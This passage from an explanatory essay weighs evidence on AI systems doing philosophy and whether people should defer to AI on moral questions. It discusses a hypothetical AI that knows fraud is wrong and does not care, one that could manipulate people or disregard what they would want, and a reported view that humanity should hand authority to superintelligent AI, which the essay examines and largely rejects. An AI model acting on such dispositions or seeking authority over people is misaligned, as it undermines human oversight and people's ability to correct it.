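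OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on both measures. Its average loss on the ranking measure was 0.080, slightly less than half the 0.173 for random scores. The loss was 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.158 for GPT-3.5, a much older model. The order roughly matched the models' general ability, though the gaps between the top models were well within the margin of error.

More surprisingly, "thinking," in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. It helped slightly in six pairs, hurt slightly in three and made no difference in one. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

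The results have several weaknesses. Cooper supplied 946 of the ratings, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Cooper. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, and the researchers' long ones were almost always strong, so a model could score well just by recognizing the style. The newest model in the ranking is from August 2025, and developers have since replaced it with more capable ones, so the finding about "thinking" may be out of date.

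### Writing philosophy

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* and found that they did not consider early language models useful for critical thinking. The philosophers complained that the models had no stable beliefs or memory and showed little initiative.

A longer study tested the quality of the writing itself. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy students and scholars from 2023 to 2025. Each year the participants proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI answers. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one of the questions, which the researchers assigned at random, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to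 5 without knowing who or what had written them. These were the average scores:

| Year | Model | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI answers scored higher on all six qualities that the participants had chosen to rate. The lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6).

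In interviews in 2023, many of the same participants dismissed AI, and one called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot." By 2024 most had accepted it as a useful assistant. In 2025 they questioned whether it could understand philosophy at all, often because it has no body and no life in which philosophical problems could arise. Their ratings of AI's abilities in philosophy rose in 2024 and fell again in 2025. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suggests that they may have been partly moving the goalposts and partly working out what they value in human philosophy.

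The two sets of judgments can be consistent, since someone can admire a text and still deny that the system that produced it was doing philosophy. But the participants also complained that AI answers lacked originality, which is hard to reconcile with the originality scores they gave when they didn't know the source.

The comparison with professors is less impressive than it looks. There were only eleven human answers a year, and a logician might have had to answer a question about art. Participants received 40 yuan a year, which gave them little incentive to write carefully. Meng and colleagues report no tests of statistical significance, and some raters dropped out. The study gives good reason to think that models improved quickly at answering set questions, but it does not show that they can write a philosophy paper as well as a professor can.

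The AI Philosophy Competition should provide a harder test. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organized it, and Forethought funded it. According to Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. AI had to produce most of each essay, but entrants could give the AI some guidance and had to report how they made the essay. The judges, who include Chalmers, John Hawthorne and Hilary Greaves, will award $6,000 for the three best essays and up to $5,000 for creative methods. The organizers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

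AI agents could also enter if a human custodian gave a real name and email address. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, describes an email from an agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but had trouble meeting this condition.

The philosopher Brian Leiter is ambivalent about the competition. In *AI Philosophy Competition* (Leiter Reports, 2026), he calls the judges good but notes that they lean toward fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. A strong essay in formal epistemology would not show that a model can write well about the meaning of life. The winning essays will also be the best of many attempts, and people may have chosen which ones to submit. The reports on methods should help readers judge how much of the credit belongs to the AI.

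Some philosophers already use AI in their published work. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on which detection software he uses and how he sets it. It is also weak evidence about the quality of AI's ideas, since an author may use a model only to tidy up the prose.

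### Answering open questions

Writing well about a philosophical problem falls far short of solving it. Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case of an AI system solving one, and says that models still struggle to produce truly innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points. A solution would also be hard to document, because philosophers have no accepted way to tell whether someone has answered a big question.

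Some philosophers are building tools that might help. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a system he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. They want to provide "philosophy on demand," meaning philosophical judgment good and quick enough to help people make important decisions. Their working prototype so far covers philosophical questions about AI research.

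Pensatura answers a question by dividing the work among AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an overall answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. It records each argument as a list of premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so people can object to that claim even if they accept every premise. It also keeps an author's original argument separate from any improved version.

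Pensatura checks some arguments with Lean, a program that mathematicians use to verify proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises once someone has written them in a formal language. Aunt Dahlia's argument would pass easily. Let p stand for "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline," and let B(p) mean that Aunt Dahlia believes p. The argument then becomes:

1. B(p)
2. For every statement q, if B(q), then q.
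3. Therefore, p.

But Lean can't check whether all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, whether the formulas mean the same as the English sentences, or whether premise 2 is a moral claim, which was the point of the good critique. Writing the argument out this way does make that critique easier to see, because premise 2, applied to p, means that if she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then he ought to.

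A proof checker can therefore catch mistakes in reasoning, but it doesn't check the premises, which philosophers usually dispute. The prototype also includes tools for assessing probabilities, but someone who rejects a premise will give it a low probability. Pensatura's records may be more useful than either, because they could show exactly which premise each side rejects and what else that side would have to give up as a result.

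### Getting philosophers to agree

Even a very good argument from an AI system might not persuade many philosophers. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) gives one reason. When an expert writes a text and a journal publishes it, both facts are evidence that its view is worth considering. The same text from a language model would have less of this evidence behind it. Readers have limited time, so they can reasonably ignore an AI's argument without finding a flaw in it.

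This reason depends on the record of AI systems so far, and it would weaken if they regularly produced good philosophy. But philosophers who follow the advice will be slow to notice any improvement. It is also a reason not to read an argument, rather than to think that the argument fails.

There is little direct evidence about whether AI is changing philosophers' minds. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey came before ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure this. A new survey might show more agreement, but if many philosophers were consulting the same few models, they could agree because they had all heard the same opinions.

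### The contrast with mathematics

AI has done far more in mathematics than in philosophy. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on more than 300 open problems. The company said the average result took about three hours of computing. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. It was part of the eighth problem on Hilbert's list. AI has done nothing comparable for the problems on Russell's list.

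This contrast fits Chalmers's view that philosophers disagree because they lack decisive arguments. Mathematicians can check a proof and accept it whether a person or an AI wrote it. Because philosophers have no such check, developers can't easily train models to get philosophical questions right, and readers can't easily tell which of a model's answers are right.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on fewer than a tenth of them. The result was still remarkable, because mathematicians can tell which attempts succeeded. If a model answered 4,000 philosophical questions and got a tenth of them right, we wouldn't know which answers to believe.

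The contrast is also some evidence against the idea that philosophers need only greater general reasoning ability to make progress. Models now have enough of this ability to solve famous mathematical problems. If philosophy required nothing else, we might expect some progress on its big questions too.

But this is not a clean test of Chalmers's explanation. Developers have put far more effort into training models to do mathematics than philosophy, and Strohmaier notes that few people have tried to use AI systems on philosophical problems in the ways he recommends. Models may also have picked up human blind spots from their training text, and a model may already have given a correct answer that nobody recognized. A fairer test would train models as intensively for philosophy as for mathematics, but developers would first have to decide what to reward. Rewarding agreement with philosophers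 would mostly teach models to repeat what philosophers already think. One alternative is to use ratings of arguments, like those that Cooper and colleagues collected.

Mathematicians disagree about how much AI's solutions are worth. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Weinberg quotes, found OpenAI's October results "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help," but thought there was a lot to learn from them.

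A mathematician can rely on a proof she doesn't understand if a program has checked every step, but a philosopher has to understand the premises of an argument about free will before she can decide whether to believe them.

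## Leaving hard questions of value to AI

Engineers can check an AI system's answer about how much weight a bridge can carry. If the question is whether it is wrong to experiment on pigs, there is no agreed answer to check against, because philosophers have not converged on one. They do not even agree that a right answer exists. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, 28% of philosophers rejected moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and he has some sympathy with their anti-realism. So an AI system could give bad moral advice for years without anyone being able to prove it.

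### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

When Chalmers analyzed the intelligence explosion in 2010, he asked whether more intelligent machines would have better values than ours. He compared two views. On David Hume's view, values are independent of rationality, so a system could want anything, however intelligent it was. On Immanuel Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right, and more intelligent systems are also more rational, an intelligence explosion should also bring a "morality explosion".

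Chalmers saw several ways for the Kantian argument to fail. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have had in mind a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be brilliant at engineering without it. Intelligence might also affect a machine's values without improving them. Even if the Kantian view is true, it is not entirely reassuring, since a machine that found our values irrational might reject them. Chalmers leaned toward Hume's view but said he could not be certain.

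A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) gives two reasons for siding with Hume. First, possible artificial minds vary much more than human ones. One might develop from a chess program and another from a program for fighting wars, and it would be strange if they ended up wanting the same things. Second, an agent has a reason to keep its desires, because if they change, its future self will stop pursuing its present goals. The first reason applies less well to today's language models, which all learn from human writing.

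Moral realism holds that there are moral facts for a machine to know, but on Hume's view knowing them would not determine what it wants. Like many swindlers, a machine could know that fraud is wrong and not care. So anyone who defers to it needs it both to find good answers and to report them honestly.

### What deferring would mean

Chalmers did not work out what moral realism or its denial would mean for someone who defers to an AI, but some consequences seem to follow.

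If moral realism is true, deferring to a wiser machine would be like deferring to a doctor, in that its judgment might be better than ours and our disagreement would not show that it was wrong. But we can check whether a doctor's patients recover, and we have no comparable way to check whether a machine's moral verdicts are true.

If moral realism is false, what is right for us may depend on what we would value after careful reflection, as some forms of anti-realism hold. The AI would then be predicting what we would value, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that this would make its task easier, because people can check such predictions. Researchers could give a thousand people the best arguments about experiments on pigs and a year to think, then ask what they had concluded. But if they disagreed, someone would have to decide whose reflection counts.

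Or perhaps questions of value have no right answers. We could still use an AI to predict what our choices would lead to and to find where our values conflict. But someone who adopted its moral verdicts would only be replacing her own values with those its developer had trained into it. Since nobody can show which of these views is true, a person who defers to an AI doesn't know whether she is getting expert judgment, a forecast or somebody else's preferences.

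### Being closer to right than we are

The best argument for deferring to an AI is that it only has to be closer to right than we are. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is likely even if AI never finds the correct answers to the important moral questions. If, to use invented numbers, people answered 60% of hard moral questions correctly and an AI answered 70% correctly, following the AI would reduce our error rate from 40% to 30%.

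The argument is sound if we know those percentages, but nobody can measure them for moral questions. The size of the errors also matters, because a machine that made fewer mistakes could still do more harm if one of them were catastrophic.

Researchers can at least test whether models identify what matters in a moral problem. The MoReBench benchmark pairs 1,000 dilemmas with checklists, written by professional philosophers, of what a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form answers covered only about 60–75% of these checklists. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that it was unfair to compare models' essays with philosophers' checklists. They asked models to write checklists too, and used another model to judge how much of the philosophers' checklists these covered.

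On a sample of 100 cases, checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' content. In 100 cases chosen to favor the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models had raised, across eleven models, and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

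This is good evidence that models can list relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as the best models, which suggests that listing considerations is easier than weighing them. GPT-5.4's checklists scored best for unique points, but GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which points were unique. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Someone who noticed every consideration but could be swayed in this way would not be a good judge to defer to.

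### Two schemes for training AI philosophers

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to get AI systems whose answers we might have reason to trust. The first is an "escalating ladder":

1. Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that are better at philosophy than most philosophers.
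3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The scheme relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, and often they can. Many people can tell that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, though they couldn't have done it themselves. But this ability may fail above some level, and people might not notice when it does. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%. The grades might also reward skill in defending a view, which would not lead systems with different starting points to agree. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, given what humans already know, philosophical ability must involve more than consistency.

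The second scheme comes from the AI researcher Carl Shulman:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another might give more to simplicity.
2. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the most successful systems the questions that nobody can check.

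This has the great advantage of using real successes and failures, but the tests may not cover the rules that matter most for ethics. Two systems could reason identically about physics while one treats our horror at cruelty as evidence that cruelty is wrong and the other treats it as a leftover of evolution. They would predict eclipses equally well, so the tests could not separate them, but they might give opposite moral advice. The small effect of "thinking" on the models that Cooper and colleagues tested is already some reason to worry about this.

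Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning about checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones, but thinks Shulman's scheme gets us about as close to the right answers as possible. That may be true, but the best available method can still be too unreliable for some uses. A commenter on the post at Forethought raised a different problem, predicting that superintelligent AI will tell us moral realism is false and that philosophers like the author will refuse to accept it. If people accept an AI's answers only when they like them, they are not really deferring to it.

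### When AI systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on the questions where they converge. How much their agreement is worth depends on how independent they are. Suppose five models each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If all five agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.986

Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five models picked up the same answer from the same texts, and that this answer also has a 70% chance of being correct. The probability that their shared answer is correct then falls to about 74%, hardly better than asking one model. So if we even moderately suspect that models are repeating a common source, their agreement loses most of its value as evidence.

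Models with similar training still disagree. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues gave chatbots philosophers' test cases in English and Japanese. One case describes someone who has never skied but learns about skiing from textbooks and videos. In an earlier survey, 68% of Japanese speakers but 19% of English speakers judged that this person knows how to ski. The chatbots disagreed with one another, and their answers varied with the language.

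These were early models, and the question was about knowledge, not ethics. But the results suggest that models with shared training data can still disagree, so their agreement can be some evidence for an answer. The results also give a reason to test for agreement in more than one language.

### Questions that humans cannot answer for AI

In his January 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues that people can't avoid the problem by keeping philosophy away from AI. Advanced systems will face situations that our concepts were not made for and will have to decide how to extend those concepts. His main example is manipulation. A superintelligent system might be able to predict how a person would respond to every possible way of making a point. Some methods of choosing which way to use would be manipulative, but we have no good account of which methods those are.

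The system often couldn't just ask us. The situation might be too complicated for a human to understand, or there might be no time. Explaining it might also raise the same problem, if we would say yes to one wording of the question and no to another.

Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects them to become able to do it as AI improves generally, so he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. A system might be able to predict exactly how we would want it to treat a borderline case of manipulation and still treat it differently.

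Carlsmith rejects several stronger demands. He does not think we need a machine whose values are so exactly right that we could make it dictator of the universe. A concept like honesty has to hold up only under the pressure that real systems will put on it, not under unlimited pressure from a machine looking for loopholes. He also thinks people do not have to solve consciousness and metaethics now, or even know what procedure would solve them. Recognizing that an AI shouldn't kill everyone takes no subtle philosophy. In his view, we have always made philosophical mistakes and most of them are not fatal. The dangerous ones are those that become permanent, perhaps through early decisions about settling space or governing the world after advanced AI arrives.

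These more modest demands seem reasonable, but checking is still difficult. Carlsmith points out that in ethics "you never get any empirical feedback," and that even a consensus may be mistaken. He also grants that different people might endorse different things on reflection, and leaves open whose reflection an AI should follow.

### Arguments, advice and authority

How much this matters depends on what people ask AI to do. Suppose a parliament is considering a ban on experiments on pigs. Its members could ask an AI for the best arguments on each side and judge them themselves. They could vote as it recommends, even where they can't follow its reasoning. Or they could give it authority, so that its decision becomes law whether or not they agree.

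Asking for arguments requires the least trust, and Zhu and Lazar's results support this use best. But Chalmers has warned that a machine might be able to make either side convincing. Members could reduce that risk by having rival systems argue against each other. Taking advice requires some reason to think the adviser is reliable, which nobody can yet provide for moral questions, but members could still refuse the advice. If they gave the AI authority, they would lose that protection. Advice can also gradually become authority, because a parliament that always follows its adviser is in effect letting it decide.

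Chalmers considered a similar division in 2010. He thought a system that answers our questions but has no goals of its own might be less risky, and could be a useful first step. He expected the arrangement to be unstable, because people would eventually build autonomous systems.

There are three main reasons for people to keep authority even if AI reasons better. The first is legitimacy, because people should have a say in the decisions that bind them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. She quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent machine, though he did not prefer it. Citizens might vote to give AI authority, much as they let courts and central banks make decisions for them, but they can take power back from those institutions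 and might not be able to take it back from a superintelligent system.

The second reason for keeping humans in control is reversibility. Keeping control is the more cautious choice when the alternative would prevent us from ever changing our minds. It is not always more cautious, because humans make irreversible mistakes too, and people can die while we wait.

The third reason is that we might never detect a machine's moral errors. People also make moral errors without noticing them, but different people make different errors, and they have discovered many of them by arguing with each other. A single system with authority everywhere would make the same error everywhere. Having several systems would help if they really were independent.

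### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about whether to hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

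Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. An autocrat might decide more efficiently, he said, but that would not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*), but had a mixed view about letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times,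 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*), and Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

In public, then, these leaders mostly agree. Altman has also called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea." There is a serious argument for the alternative view, which Mills attributes to some Anthropic employees. Its supporters think that if AI proves to be better than every human at averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people should use if statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

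The comparison works for cars because anyone can count crashes, and almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. It doesn't carry over to questions where people disagree about what counts as better. Others expect a handover without endorsing it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a lecture in which Ball said that many people in the industry share the intuition that a handover is inevitable, not the belief that it is good. He urged his audience to reject that intuition. Even if the prediction that people will give up control is correct, it doesn't show that they should.

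Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but it does not separate questions of value from questions of fact. A system that decides which of two patients receives a liver is completing a medical task. It can estimate how long each patient would live, and people can check those estimates against what happens to similar patients. But whether a younger patient should come before a sicker one is a moral question, and someone has to answer it before the system can choose. Neither Amodei's distinction nor his rivals' calls for human control specify who should answer it.
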